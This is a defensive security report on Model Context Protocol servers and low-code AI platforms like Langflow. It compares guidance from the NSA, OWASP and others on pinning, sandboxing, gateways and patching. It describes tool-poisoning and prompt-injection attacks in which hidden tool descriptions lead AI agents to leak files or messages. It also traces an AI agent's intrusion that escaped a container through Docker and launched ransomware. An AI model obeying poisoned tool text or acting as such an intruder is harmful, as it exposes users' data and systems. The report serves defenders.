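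The July 2026 version deprecated automatic registration and added a check against mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who runs one authorisation server tricks the host into sending it a login code issued by an honest one. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the host to compare the issuer named in the response with the one where it began the login. However, authorisation servers "should" include the issuer's name but are not required to. If a server neither names the issuer nor advertises that it does so, the host proceeds without the check.

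Authorisation is still optional under the protocol. A remote server that supports it "should" follow the OAuth rules, but a server that lets in everyone also complies. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) incorrectly reports that the 2026 version mandates OAuth 2.1.

### What the July 2026 release removed

Under the previous version of the MCP specification, a remote server could give each host a session ID when it connected, and the host repeated the ID in every later request. *The New MCP Specification*, an Akamai analysis by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, describes these IDs as valuable to attackers, who could use a stolen one to impersonate a logged-in user. The 2026 version removes them. The change matters less for servers that also checked a token on every request, since they would already have rejected an attacker who had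 only the ID.

The release also restricts when a server may prompt the user. Servers could previously send prompts at any time, so a compromised one might have displayed a fake password request while the accountant was doing something else. According to a preview of the release (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server may now prompt the user only while it is handling a request from the host, which earlier versions recommended but did not require. A malicious server can still ask a deceptive question during a call that the accountant requested.

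*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that since March 2025, hosts have had to use the one-time secret that protects login codes. Zavodchik and colleagues instead attribute this requirement to the later release.

### What developers now have to do themselves

Without sessions, a server no longer has a built-in way to remember a task it has paused. Instead, it can give the host data describing the task, which the host sends back with the user's answer. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that the host could alter this data before returning it.

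Suppose a bookkeeping company runs an MCP server for many firms. A dishonest customer asks the server to pay an invoice. The server asks for his approval and sends him a block of data recording the invoice, the amount and the firm that will pay. He replaces his own firm's name with another firm's and returns the block with his approval. If the server accepts the block without checking it for changes, the other firm pays his bill.

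The server can prevent this by attaching a signature that only it can produce and rejecting any block that no longer matches it. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a study of security checks in agent software, notes that the specification requires such protection when the data affects permissions or business decisions. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that the specification doesn't prescribe a method, so each developer must build or choose one.

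A signature would not stop someone from returning another user's unaltered block. The server would also need to tie each block to one user, which the specification only recommends. For actions that must not happen twice, such as payments, the specification requires the server to reject a second use of the same block.

Developers can also have the server issue an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the model includes in later calls. The maintainers see the identifier's visibility to the model as an advantage, but the company Backslash Security considers it a risk because anyone who can read the conversation or its logs can copy the identifier. The risk is small if the server checks that the basket belongs to the user whose token came with the request, but serious if the server treats the identifier as proof of identity.

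Zavodchik and colleagues give two more examples of data that a server shouldn't trust. Hosts can now attach descriptive information to each request, which an attacker could use to claim administrator status. An attacker could also name a harmless tool in the request's header and a dangerous one in its body, to get past a gateway that reads only the header. The new version requires servers to reject such mismatches, but that helps only if developers implement the check. Long-running background tasks also need limits, because an attacker could start many resource-intensive ones and disconnect.

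### How many servers have caught up

Nobody seems to have published a count of servers that follow the July 2026 rules. GitHub (2026) supported the new version before its release, and the four main developer kits supported it on release day. Other vendors announced support within days, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. Anthropic, whose directory listed more than 950 servers, was still introducing the new version across its products at the release, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

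Smaller developers have little reason to update quickly. The main development kits still work with older software, and the maintainers promise to keep deprecated features for at least 12 months, so automatic registration will remain available until at least July 2027. This spares users sudden failures but also keeps weak servers running.

The best evidence on the wider population of servers predates the release. Zhou and colleagues used search engines that index internet-connected machines to find 7,973 live remote servers.

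| Login required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Shortly before July 2026, nearly sixteen months after the first OAuth rules, fewer than a third of these servers used OAuth. Most of the servers without a login that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone could have retrieved more than 5,000 records from it, with names, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

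The researchers tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in how each used OAuth, 325 in all. Flaws involving automatic registration appeared in 96.6% of the servers. That percentage can't be applied to all OAuth servers, because the sample included only servers that offered automatic registration and made up about 5% of the OAuth servers the researchers had found.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports a much worse figure from July 2026, when 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth, though some of these may have been protected by a static key. Padilla tested the servers without an account, so the audit probably over-represents servers that let strangers in. He also found that 41.6% of the servers he had confirmed in one scan were gone three days later, so any count of these servers quickly becomes outdated.

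### What a valid login cannot prevent

Stronger authentication keeps out unauthorized users and limits what a stolen credential can do, but it does not control how a server uses access the user has knowingly granted. A send-only token that expired every hour would not have stopped postmark-mcp from copying outgoing email, although it would have kept the server from reading old messages.

Approvals within the host have the same weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a test in which OX Security connected a malicious server to Claude Code, running the older model Haiku 3.5. The server first requested a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow such access. It then requested a type of file that often holds passwords and received it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this was the documented effect of the "always-allow"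 setting, and that the model's ability to spot malicious content was not a security boundary.

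## Vetting, pinning and isolating MCP servers

A valid login does not make an MCP server trustworthy, so companies also need to control which servers their staff run, how those servers change and what they can reach. Four sets of guidance cover these controls.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) contains advice for organisations that use MCP in high-stakes work. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include employees of Anthropic, Google and IBM, published *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026). OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common software flaws, has a beta list of risks called the *MCP Top 10*. The most relevant entry here is *Software Supply Chain Attacks & Dependency Tampering* (2025). Model Context Protocol's own *Security Best Practices* is mainly for developers of hosts and servers.

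### Keeping an inventory and an approved list

Suppose the accountant's firm has 40 staff and nobody knows which MCP servers they use. The firm starts with an inventory that records each server's version, owner and purpose, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. The NSA would also include each server's patch history and known security concerns.

The NSA advises companies to scan their networks regularly for unreported MCP servers, since these servers may change ports. A scan will miss most local servers, because they exchange text directly with the host and don't open a port. Companies therefore also have to read the settings files of the AI applications on each machine. Socket found malicious npm packages that added an MCP server to victims' coding assistants, and reading those files could have exposed it.

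Next, the firm decides which servers staff may use, copies the approved ones to its own package repository, and sets its AI applications to refuse anything else. OWASP also advises blocking direct downloads from the public internet. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a package with the same name as one of the firm's internal packages, and a developer's machine might download the attacker's version by default.

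An inventory also helps after an incident. Copies of postmark-mcp kept running after the package disappeared from npm, and a firm with an up-to-date inventory could have found its copies within minutes.

The main weakness of an approved list is that people bypass it. OWASP notes that developers and data scientists often set up unapproved servers for convenience or experiments. Slow approval, such as a three-week wait, will probably lead to more unapproved servers.

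### Checking the publisher and the code

A reviewer should start by checking the website of the company whose service the server uses. Postmark directed developers to GitHub in its own instructions, so a reviewer who read them would have had reason to question a package on npm.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends using a server that the service provider hosts itself, such as GitHub's server for GitHub. This avoids both imitators and the abandoned example servers that coding agents keep installing.

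The reviewer then reads the code and the tool descriptions. They need to check the copy that users will install, because the fake Oura Ring server had clean source code on GitHub but malware in the archive that users downloaded. The NSA advises organisations that have a code audit process to give MCP servers their strictest review. Few reviewers could read all of a server's code and its dependencies, as Corelight's single server depended on 69 packages. Automated scanners missed most of the malicious servers that Zhao and colleagues built.

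The Coalition for Secure AI and OWASP also call for digital signatures, which show who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is safe. If the publisher of postmark-mcp had signed every release, the signature on the malicious version would also have been valid.

The Coalition for Secure AI goes further and says organisations must run servers in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can prove which code is running. These environments protect a server from a compromised machine or a dishonest administrator. They would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the processor would only have confirmed that it was running the attacker's program. For a small accounting firm, setting them up is a lot of work for little protection against the attacks seen so far.

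### Pinning versions and fingerprinting descriptions

Pinning means locking software to an exact version so that it cannot change unless someone decides to change it. The firm records the approved version of the server and of every package it depends on, along with a hash of each file. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character does. The installer refuses any file whose hash doesn't match. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends hashes instead of version ranges, and Corelight's experience shows why the dependencies need hashes too.

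Pinning only postpones a malicious update, since the firm will eventually move to a newer version, but the delay helps if someone else discovers the problem first. The public warning about postmark-mcp came eight days after the malicious release. A firm that refused any release less than two weeks old would never have installed the package, because it existed for ten days at most.

A firm can't pin a remote server, because the operator can replace the code at any time. It can fingerprint the tool descriptions instead:

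1. When the firm approves a server, the host or a separate program records a hash of each tool's full definition.
2. Whenever the server sends its list of tools, the program computes the hashes again.
3. If a hash has changed or a new tool has appeared, the program blocks that tool until someone has read the new text.

The hash should cover the tool's main description and the names, descriptions and default values of its input fields. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can add hidden fields or malicious default values while the tool still appears compatible. Each tool needs its own hash because a server may show different tools to users with different permissions.

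The NSA describes an attack demonstrated by Invariant Labs that this procedure would probably have caught. A malicious server connected alongside a genuine WhatsApp server offered a harmless tool at installation, then switched to malicious instructions after its second use. These instructions caused the AI application to reveal the user's WhatsApp messages.

MCP itself offers little protection against such a switch. The July 2026 version forbids servers from changing their tools as a side effect of other requests, but a malicious server can ignore the rule. Tools may still change over time, and the protocol relies on the server to announce changes, so a host that only waits for announcements will miss any change the server hides.

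A fingerprint shows that text has changed, not whether the change is harmful, so a person still has to read the new text. The fingerprint also can't detect a change in the server's code or an instruction hidden in a tool's result.

### Running servers in a sandbox

The firm could run a local email server in a restricted environment where the server can only open one folder of invoices, read one mail key and contact one mail service. The operating system enforces these limits. The NSA names suitable features, such as AppContainers on Windows and SELinux on Linux.

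Documents from OWASP and Model Context Protocol list containers as a way to isolate a server, but the Coalition for Secure AI warns against relying on them as a strong security boundary and suggests adding stronger isolation, such as gVisor or Kata Containers. The July attack on a Langflow server supports the Coalition's warning, since the container there had control of Docker.

The NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI also seem to disagree about where a server should run. The NSA prefers a local server for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks, while the Coalition considers all-local set-ups suitable for development and personal use but possibly too weak for sensitive production data. Part of the difference is in how they use the word "local". The Coalition means a server on the same machine as the AI application. The NSA advises deploying servers locally and making them available for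 internal use, which could also mean a machine that the organisation runs for its staff. A server on a locked-down company machine would satisfy both recommendations.

### Narrow tools and separate zones

Least privilege also applies to individual tools. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends giving each tool one clear purpose, such as running a fixed database query rather than any query. The accountant's assistant could then look up a supplier by number but could not export the whole supplier table, even if hidden instructions told it to.

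The Coalition for Secure AI warns developers not to rely on the model to use a powerful tool safely, partly because someone may later swap in a weaker model. Shaikh and Montaruli's tests showed that resistance varies widely between models, but a limit built into the tool stays the same when the model changes.

The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. Weather and currency tools might go in one group and tools that access customer records in another. If the firm gave each group its own agent, this would also protect against tool shadowing, because the model that read a calculator tool's poisoned description would have no email tool.

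### Sending calls through a gateway

A gateway is a program between the host and the MCP servers that checks each tool call against the company's rules, blocks forbidden calls and keeps a record. A rule might let only accounting staff use the email tool, or reject any call that contains text formatted like a private key.

The NSA recommends logging the exact contents of each call, the identities involved and, where practical, a hash of the result. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends logging the prompt that led to the call. These logs would help an investigator, but they would also contain invoices, customer details and any password a user had typed, so the firm has to protect them as carefully as the original data.

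The Coalition for Secure AI recommends gateways for central logging. The NSA is more cautious, describing security proxies that understand MCP as limited and still maturing. Some of these limits come from the proxy's position between the host and the server. The maker of mcpwall, which filters calls to local servers, acknowledges that it cannot detect a malicious package that has replaced a genuine one, because both communicate with the host in the same way. Mcpwall also protects only the servers connected to it.

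A gateway could not have detected the copied email either, because the server added the outside address after the call had passed through.

### Approval prompts

A useful approval prompt names the server and the tool and shows every field in full. Cursor's prompt did not do this in Invariant Labs' demonstration. The host should ask for approval before each sensitive call, because a single "always allow" can give access to files the user did not have in mind.

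Some hosts might skip the prompt when a tool is labeled read-only. The server's developer writes that label, and the Model Context Protocol requires hosts to treat such labels as untrusted unless they trust the server.

The main objection to approval prompts is that people stop reading them. The Coalition for Secure AI lists approval fatigue as a threat and notes that attackers could cause it by flooding users with requests, but it doesn't give a measured rate at which people click through. The Model Context Protocol proposal on one-click installation warns that users get used to running commands labelled as MCP servers without examining them.

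The Coalition for Secure AI nevertheless advises companies that find the risk of dangerous calls unacceptable to prevent ordinary users from disabling the prompts. Alternatively, it suggests that the server ask the user to confirm. That protects against a confused model, but a malicious server can leave out the question.

Showing users fewer and better approval prompts is a reasonable response to prompt fatigue. If the accountant emails 50 invoices and 48 go to existing customers, the host could ask only about the two new addresses. The firm would need a reliable list of existing customers that neither the model nor the server can edit.

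### Where the guidance differs

The table compares the four sources. The OWASP column covers its supply-chain entry, and the last column covers both the best practices and the specification for tool calls.

| Defence | NSA | Coalition for Secure AI | OWASP | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved servers | Internal registry | Approved list with documented reviews | Approved registries | No advice |
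| Checks before use | Strictest available code audit | Signatures and scans | Signatures and scans | Must show the command in one-click installs |
| Version pinning | No advice | Yes, with hashes | Yes | No advice |
| Changes to tool definitions | Describes the problem but no remedy | Suggests signatures | Signatures, and alerts for unauthorised changes | Server should announce them |
| Sandbox | Yes | Yes, with more than a container | Yes | Recommended but optional |
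| Gateway | With caution | Yes | No advice | No advice |
| Approval prompts | Criticises weak ones | Lock on, but don't rely on them alone | No advice | Recommended but optional |

The NSA's guidance warns that a trusted server can gain new abilities without anyone approving the change, but surprisingly, it recommends neither pinning nor fingerprints. A firm could have followed the guidance and still received the malicious update to postmark-mcp. The advice to deploy and maintain servers locally would have helped if the firm had taken it to mean keeping its own copy of the code.

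Microsoft's *Tool Poisoning*, a guide to an entry on OWASP's list, recommends keeping a registry of approved tools, verifying them with checksums or signatures, and using fixed versions instead of "latest".

### Which part of the system has to act

A company can't apply all of these defences itself. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) sorted 49 attacks by the part of the system that can stop each one earliest, then judged which of them 13 existing defence tools could address.

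| Part of the system | Example of its job | Attacks | Highest coverage by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry or marketplace | Check publishers and updates | 6 | 100% |
| Server | Check inputs and isolate tools | 6 | 50% |
| Network connection | Keep outsiders from altering messages | 4 | 50% |
| Model provider | Train the model to resist hidden instructions | 9 | 44% |
| Host application | Limit and approve tool calls | 13 | 38% |
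| Client software | Check what servers send back | 11 | 36% |

Rostamzadeh and colleagues counted an attack as covered if a tool was in a position to detect, block or limit it, but they did not test how often the tools would succeed. The network percentage is also less reliable because it is based on only four attacks, two of which were covered.

The study's tables are inconsistent about registries. The summary lists the tool ToolHive as covering all six registry attacks, but the attack-by-attack table shows it covering none of them, including tool poisoning. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also name the supply chain as one of the least protected areas, although the summary gives it the highest coverage. Even a good registry tool protects users only if registries use it, and most of the marketplaces OX Security tested did not review its submission.

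The thin coverage of hosts is more believable, because most hosts Huang and colleagues tested accepted tool descriptions without checking them. Hosts are also a good place for a company to focus its effort. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that the host has access to the tool definitions and the intended action before anything happens, and a company can choose which host its staff use.

However, their six parts leave out the service behind the server. Postmark was the only outside system that received the accountant's email with the extra address, so a defence against that attack had to act between the server and Postmark or at Postmark itself.

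### Testing the defences against three attacks

The table assesses the defences against three attacks. In the first, an update adds a line that blind-copies email, as in postmark-mcp. In the second, a calculator's description tells the model to copy private files into a tool call. In the third, a local server that is malicious from its first version steals saved passwords and sends them to the attacker's address. The verdicts are based on how each attack works, not on trials.

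| Defence | Blind-copy line in an update | Poisoned description | Malicious from first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher check | Stops it if someone consults Postmark | Helps only against imitators | Helps only against imitators |
| Review before approval | Passes the clean version | Works if the reviewer spots the instruction | Works if the reviewer spots the code |
| Pinned version | Delays it | No help if poisoned from the start | No help |
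| Description fingerprint | Misses it | Catches only a later change | No help |
| Sandbox and outbound filtering | Miss it | Can keep a local server from sending the files on | Stop much of the theft |
| Gateway | Misses it | Can block a call that contains a key | Misses it |
| Full approval prompt | Misses it | Works if the user reads it | Misses it |
| Recipient rule outside the server | Stops it | No help against file theft | No help against password theft |

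The blind copy is the hardest to catch once the malicious version is running. The server contacted only Postmark, so outbound filtering, which limits the outside addresses a machine may contact, would not have stopped the copy. OWASP's advice to look for plugins that contact unknown domains would not have helped either.

Restricting recipients would have stopped it. The firm would run its own small mail service and keep the Postmark key there. The MCP server would send each message to this service, which would forward it to Postmark only if every recipient, including blind copies, was on the firm's customer list.

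The rule has to be outside the MCP server, because an attacker who controls the server's code can delete any check inside it. The server must not have the Postmark key either, or it could bypass the firm's mail service. The firm would have to add new customers to the list, and an attacker who got an address onto it could still receive mail.

Defenders have more options against the poisoned description because the stolen text has to pass through the host, where a gateway or a careful user can see it. If the calculator is a local program with no network access, it can receive the key but can't send it anywhere. None of this helps much if the calculator runs on the attacker's computer and the call gets through, because the attacker then has the key.

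Pinning a server that was malicious from the start, as most of those OX Security flagged seem to have been, would preserve the malicious version. A sandbox is better in this case because it limits the damage even if the reviewer missed the malicious code. It still can't protect data that the server needs for its job, such as the health records that a fake Oura server would handle.

### What the defences cost

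None of the four guidance documents reports how many attacks a defence prevented or how much staff time it took. Corelight's figures give a rough idea of the workload. Its server ran with 15 sets of dependencies in five weeks, so reviewing each set would have meant about three reviews a week. A firm with ten such servers would face about 30 a week.

Pinning lets the firm review those changes together once a month. It also delays security fixes, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends forced upgrades for servers with known vulnerabilities. A firm that adopts a two-week waiting period therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes, and someone has to check that an update labelled urgent comes from the publisher.

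## Hardening low-code AI platforms and limiting a break-in

Waiting two weeks before each update makes sense for an MCP package that might turn malicious. The same delay would be dangerous on a Langflow server that strangers can reach, because attackers began exploiting one Langflow flaw less than a day after it was published.

### How quickly attackers used a Langflow flaw

CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in Langflow, let strangers run code through the platform's public workflows. Sysdig recorded attacks exploiting the flaw on decoy servers it ran with several cloud providers.

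| Date and time (UTC) | Event | Time since the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2026, 20:05 | The advisory appears on GitHub | |
| 18 March, 16:04 | First attack on a decoy | 20 hours |
| 18 March, 20:55 | An attacker starts copying keys and passwords | 25 hours |
| 25 March | CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalog | 8 days |
| 8 April | Deadline for US federal agencies | 22 days |
| 14 April | Langflow 1.9.0 fixes the flaw | 28 days |

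An operator who installed version 1.9.0 on its release day had been running vulnerable software for 27 days since the attacks began. The release date comes from CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026); The Hacker News gives a date one day later. The federal deadline fell about three weeks after the first theft.

Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that the deadline binds only federal agencies, but CISA recommends it as a benchmark for everyone. That benchmark is far too slow for a server on the open internet.

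The attacks came from six internet addresses in 48 hours. Four of them sent identical scans and the other two sent stolen data to the same machine, so there may have been only two operators. Nobody had published attack code, and the attackers apparently worked from the text of the advisory. If two operators could find decoys at several cloud providers within a day, they probably found real servers too.

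Sysdig cites Zero Day Clock, a project that found the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. That median covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited, so a company doesn't have to fix everything within hours. Sysdig also puts the median time to install a patch at about 20 days, which is the more worrying number for anyone running an exposed platform.

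Patching works much better against attackers who exploit a flaw long after its fix is released. The JADEPUFFER operator got in through a flaw that Langflow had fixed 15 months earlier. In the second half of August 2026, CrowdSec saw 275 addresses trying another flaw, CVE-2026-33497. Langflow had fixed it in version 1.7.1 and had since reached 1.11.5, so a prompt upgrade would have defeated all of those attempts. Upgrading can't protect a server in the weeks before a fix exists or undo a theft.

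The measures below appear in rough order of how many of the recorded attacks each would have stopped.

### Keeping the server off the public internet

Most of the recorded attacks on Langflow began with a request from outside the company's network. A firewall that admits only traffic from inside would have stopped them, whichever version of Langflow the server ran. The main exception is attacks using CVE-2025-34291, which worked through an employee's browser.

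Langflow's *API keys and authentication* tells operators never to expose the server's ports directly to the internet, and to put the server behind a reverse proxy that requires a login. A reverse proxy is a program that receives every incoming request and passes on only those it accepts. Its login check is separate from Langflow's, so a mistake in Langflow's check does not let a stranger in. Langflow's *Security*, written for version 1.8, requires companies that offer Langflow to outside customers to enforce logins outside the Langflow container, because the software does not isolate its users from one another.

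Some workflows must accept outside requests. The accountant's invoice workflow doesn't, because Langflow can contact the mailbox itself. If a payment company reports each payment by web request, the proxy can pass on requests to that one address but block access to the workflow editor. For a public chatbot, the company can put the chat page on its own website and have that site's server call Langflow with a key. Sysdig advised operators who could not yet upgrade to block the address for public workflows or turn that feature off.

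Operators can also expose a server by accident. Docker's usual port option opens the port on all of the machine's network interfaces, and the quick-start command in Langflow's Docker guide uses that option.

### Requiring a login and changing the defaults

Langflow's official packages now turn off automatic login by default, the setting that made every visitor a superuser. Several other defaults still suit a single user on a laptop better than a shared server.

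| Langflow setting | Default in 1.13 | Safer value on a shared server | Effect of the safer value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `LANGFLOW_ENABLE_SIGNUP` | True | False | Only superusers can create accounts |
| `LANGFLOW_CORS_ORIGINS` | Any website | The company's own addresses | Other websites can't read Langflow's replies |
| `LANGFLOW_REFRESH_SECURE` | False | True | The login cookie travels only over encrypted connections |
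| `LANGFLOW_ALLOW_CUSTOM_COMPONENTS` | True | False | Users can't run their own code |
| `LANGFLOW_MCP_SERVER_DOCKER_HARDENING` | False | True | MCP servers started through Docker can't open the host's files |

Open sign-up is a limited risk because new accounts stay inactive until a superuser activates them. The setting that controls which other websites are permitted matters more. It was one of the three weaknesses behind CVE-2025-34291, and it still allows any site by default. Langflow blocked that attack by changing the cookie's default so that browsers normally don't send it with requests that other websites trigger. But a company that runs Langflow's web page and server on unrelated domains has to reverse that change, and then needs an exact list of permitted sites.

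Turning off custom components is the most effective setting in the table for a company whose staff only run finished workflows. However, IBM reported a way around this block that affected every release up to 1.11.1. According to Langflow's documentation, these settings control whether code may run but do not limit what it does once it is running. The optional sandbox does limit it by running code in a small virtual machine, but it covers only the Python Interpreter component and an older Python tool.

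Langflow allows five login attempts a minute from each IP address. An attacker with 1,000 addresses could still make 5,000 attempts a minute, so the superuser's password has to be long and unique.

### Upgrading to Langflow 1.13

Advice about which version is safe goes out of date quickly. In July 2026 Clark recommended Langflow 1.3.0 or later, but 1.3.0 was still vulnerable to CVE-2026-33017. The Hacker News recommended at least 1.9.1, which also fixed CVE-2026-55255, a flaw in the separation between users that CISA had added to its catalog on 7 July. Within days of the first JADEPUFFER report, IBM (2026) disclosed another vulnerability in public workflows, fixed in 1.10.2. Since October the minimum safe version has been 1.13.0.

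Between April and October, Langflow needed at least eight releases to fix published flaws, or about one every four weeks. A firm that can't patch that often has a strong reason to put the server behind a firewall or stop using it.

Moving a Langflow installation with automatic login to version 1.13 takes some preparation. The steps below combine instructions from Langflow and The Hacker News.

1. Limit access to a few trusted machines, and back up the database, the secret key and the uploaded files.
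2. While still signed in, set a password on the existing superuser account.
3. Turn automatic login off in the settings, and enter that account's name and password there.
4. Install version 1.13.0 or later with the same database and secret key.
5. Sign in from a fresh browser session and check that the workflows are present.

Step 2 matters because Langflow may have given the account a generated password that nobody has seen. The password in the settings file doesn't replace it, so an operator who skips this step can't sign in to the account that owns the workflows. Recovering access involves temporarily turning automatic login back on, which is safe only while outsiders can't reach the server.

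If an old settings file still sets automatic login to true, that line overrides the new default, and the upgraded server continues to log everyone in automatically.

Replacing a Langflow Docker container can delete its data. By default, Langflow keeps its database and secret key inside the container, so deleting the old container deletes both. Without the original secret key, Langflow can't decrypt its saved credentials. Langflow's Docker guide explains how to copy the files out first. That copy contains both the encrypted credentials and the key that decrypts them, so it needs as much protection as the server.

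Upgrading to Langflow 1.13.2 makes users sign in again, but access tokens that Langflow has already issued stay valid until they expire. Turning off automatic login does not cancel them either. IBM says the superuser tokens issued by automatic login lasted 365 days, so a token stolen in early October 2026 could work until October 2027. By default, Langflow signs its tokens with the secret key, so replacing the key should cancel them. Langflow supplies a script that re-encrypts the saved credentials with the new key.

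### Moving secrets out of the platform

Clark advises against running servers like Langflow with AI provider keys or cloud credentials in their environment, where the attackers in both March and June searched first. He recommends a secrets manager, a separate service that stores credentials and releases them only to programs with permission.

A secrets manager gives less protection than this advice suggests, because the invoice workflow still needs the mail key. Langflow must be able to retrieve the key, and so can an attacker who controls Langflow. Intruder's page on CVE-2025-3248 gives a second-hand example, quoting a social media post about research by Microsoft in which an AI agent went from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to copying the contents of a Microsoft secrets manager in five minutes.

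The manager can release a key only to the workflow that needs it, record every request and, for services that support it, issue credentials that expire within an hour. Langflow can store references to keys instead of the keys themselves, so an intruder who copied its whole database would not find the keys there. The `LANGFLOW_REMOVE_API_KEYS` setting also keeps keys out of saved workflows.

The firm can keep its most dangerous credentials where Langflow cannot access them. The small mail service that checks recipients, described earlier as a defence against postmark-mcp, would work here too. An intruder on the Langflow server could use it to email existing customers, but could not read old messages or write to anyone else.

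### Filtering outbound traffic

The usual way to filter outbound traffic is to block everything except what the workflows need. For the accountant's invoice workflow, the firm would permit the mailbox, the AI company, the supplier database and the outgoing mail service. Arize's *Network security*, the guide to the AI monitoring tool Phoenix, describes doing this with either firewall rules based on network addresses or a proxy that checks each web address against a list.

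Large AI companies run on shared cloud networks, so a firewall rule that permits a provider's whole address range may also permit an attacker who rents a machine there. JADEPUFFER's control server in July was on Google's cloud. A proxy avoids this by checking names instead of addresses, but an attacker's code can ignore the setting that tells programs to use the proxy. The firewall therefore also has to block every connection that does not go through the proxy.

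The filter should also block the internal address where cloud machines get their login credentials. Kestra's *Harden your deployment with isolation and network controls* recommends this because Kestra, like Langflow, is a workflow platform that makes arbitrary web requests and runs scripts by design. Langflow has its own protection against requests to internal addresses, but it checks the built-in components and would not restrict code that an intruder runs directly.

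An outbound traffic filter would have blocked much of what intruders did on Langflow servers, including downloading botnet programs, flooding websites and attacking a database elsewhere, but it would not have stopped all data theft. In July the JADEPUFFER agent made Langflow return the results of the agent's scripts in error messages, which left the server as ordinary replies to the attacker's own requests. A short key could be stolen the same way, and only blocking the incoming request would prevent that.

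### Separating the platform from production systems and from Docker

The platform should run on its own part of the network, with routes only to the systems its workflows use. Access over each route should follow least privilege, so the invoice workflow would get a database login that can only read the supplier table. An intruder who stole that login could still copy the supplier list, but could not do what JADEPUFFER did to its target.

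Langflow also doesn't need access to the Docker socket, the channel through which programs send Docker commands. Operators sometimes give a container this access because a tool inside it starts other containers. In July, the agent used that access to try to take over the host. The Hacker News regards unrestricted socket access as a misconfiguration. If another tool in the container needs the socket, a small filter can pass on only the commands that tool uses.

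Clark also recommends running the container under an account without administrator rights and preventing the system from starting programs stored in folders the container can write to. That would hinder a compiled program such as ENCFORGE but do little against the agent's Python scripts, because the Python interpreter that runs them is already installed.

The protections outside the platform (the firewall, the outbound filter, narrow database logins and no access to the Docker socket) work the same way for Flowise and n8n. Given the known flaws in these products, operators should also prioritize protecting a Flowise API token like an administrator's password and retiring any public n8n forms they no longer use. Anyone who suspects that an intruder has read files on an n8n server should replace both the passwords and the login-signing secret stored there.

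### The JADEPUFFER attacks, link by link

This table applies the measures to Clark's account of the two attacks. The first eight steps are from June and the last three from July. The verdicts are inferred from how each step worked, since nobody has rerun the attacks with the controls in place.

| What the agent did | Control that breaks the link | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ran code on an exposed Langflow server | Firewall, or Langflow 1.3.0 or later | Later Langflow flaws, if the operator relies on the upgrade |
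| Searched the environment for keys | Secrets manager | Keys that Langflow itself may request |
| Copied Langflow's database | References in place of stored keys | User records and workflows |
| Opened file storage with a default password | A unique password, or no network route | Nothing, for this step |
| Scheduled a task to contact the attacker | Outbound filtering | A return through the same flaw |
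| Logged in to MySQL as root | No administrator logins from the internet | Attacks from inside the network |
| Added an administrator to Nacos | The same restriction on MySQL | Separate flaws in Nacos, if it is also exposed |
| Encrypted settings and deleted databases | Offline backups | Downtime while staff restore the data |
| Used Docker to reach the host machine | No Docker socket in the container | Flaws in the container software |
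| Tried to download ransomware | Outbound filtering | Code sent through Langflow itself |
| Launched the ransomware on the host | Offline copies of models and data | Work since the last copy |

A firewall in front of Langflow would have stopped both attacks on that server at the first step. It probably would not have protected the database in June, because the operator could have attacked it from any other machine, and only the database's owner could have prevented that.

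The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists the underlying problems as poor control of what a company exposes, missing patches and excessive privileges. None of the controls in the table is specific to AI agents, but the agent's speed leaves less time to notice a missing one.

### Detecting an intruder

Sysdig describes behaviour that reveals intruders whichever flaw they use. In March, every attacker on its decoys made Langflow run a system command, then sent the output to an outside machine.

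| Sign | Where it appeared | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow starts a command shell | March attacks | A workflow that runs commands |
| Langflow reads password or settings files | March attacks | Some custom components |
| A new scheduled task contacts an outside address | June attack | An administrator's maintenance script |
| A connection to an unfamiliar address | March and June attacks | A new workflow |
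| Langflow asks Docker to create a container | July attack | None in a standard installation |
| Many files gain the ending ".locked" | Built into ENCFORGE | Very unlikely |

Scanning for known malicious files would have missed the ransomware, which no antivirus product detected when Clark checked it. The agent's scripts in July would also have been hard to detect by inspecting incoming requests, because it sent the first script one harmless-looking line at a time and encoded the later ones.

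Behaviour is harder to disguise, but the signs near the top of the table will produce false alarms on a platform built to run code. A careful intruder can also read the environment from inside Langflow's Python process without starting a shell. The alarms work best on a server where custom code is off and the outbound filter permits only a few destinations, because almost any unusual activity then stands out. Refused connections in the filter's log are a useful warning on their own.

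The response has to be fast as well. In July the agent took five minutes and 24 seconds to build a way out of the container, so an email that someone reads the next morning would come too late. The firm can let the system disconnect the server automatically when it detects a sign with no innocent cause, such as a request to create a container. A person should probably check a new outbound connection first, since staff would soon disable the alarm if it cut off a working platform every time someone built a workflow.

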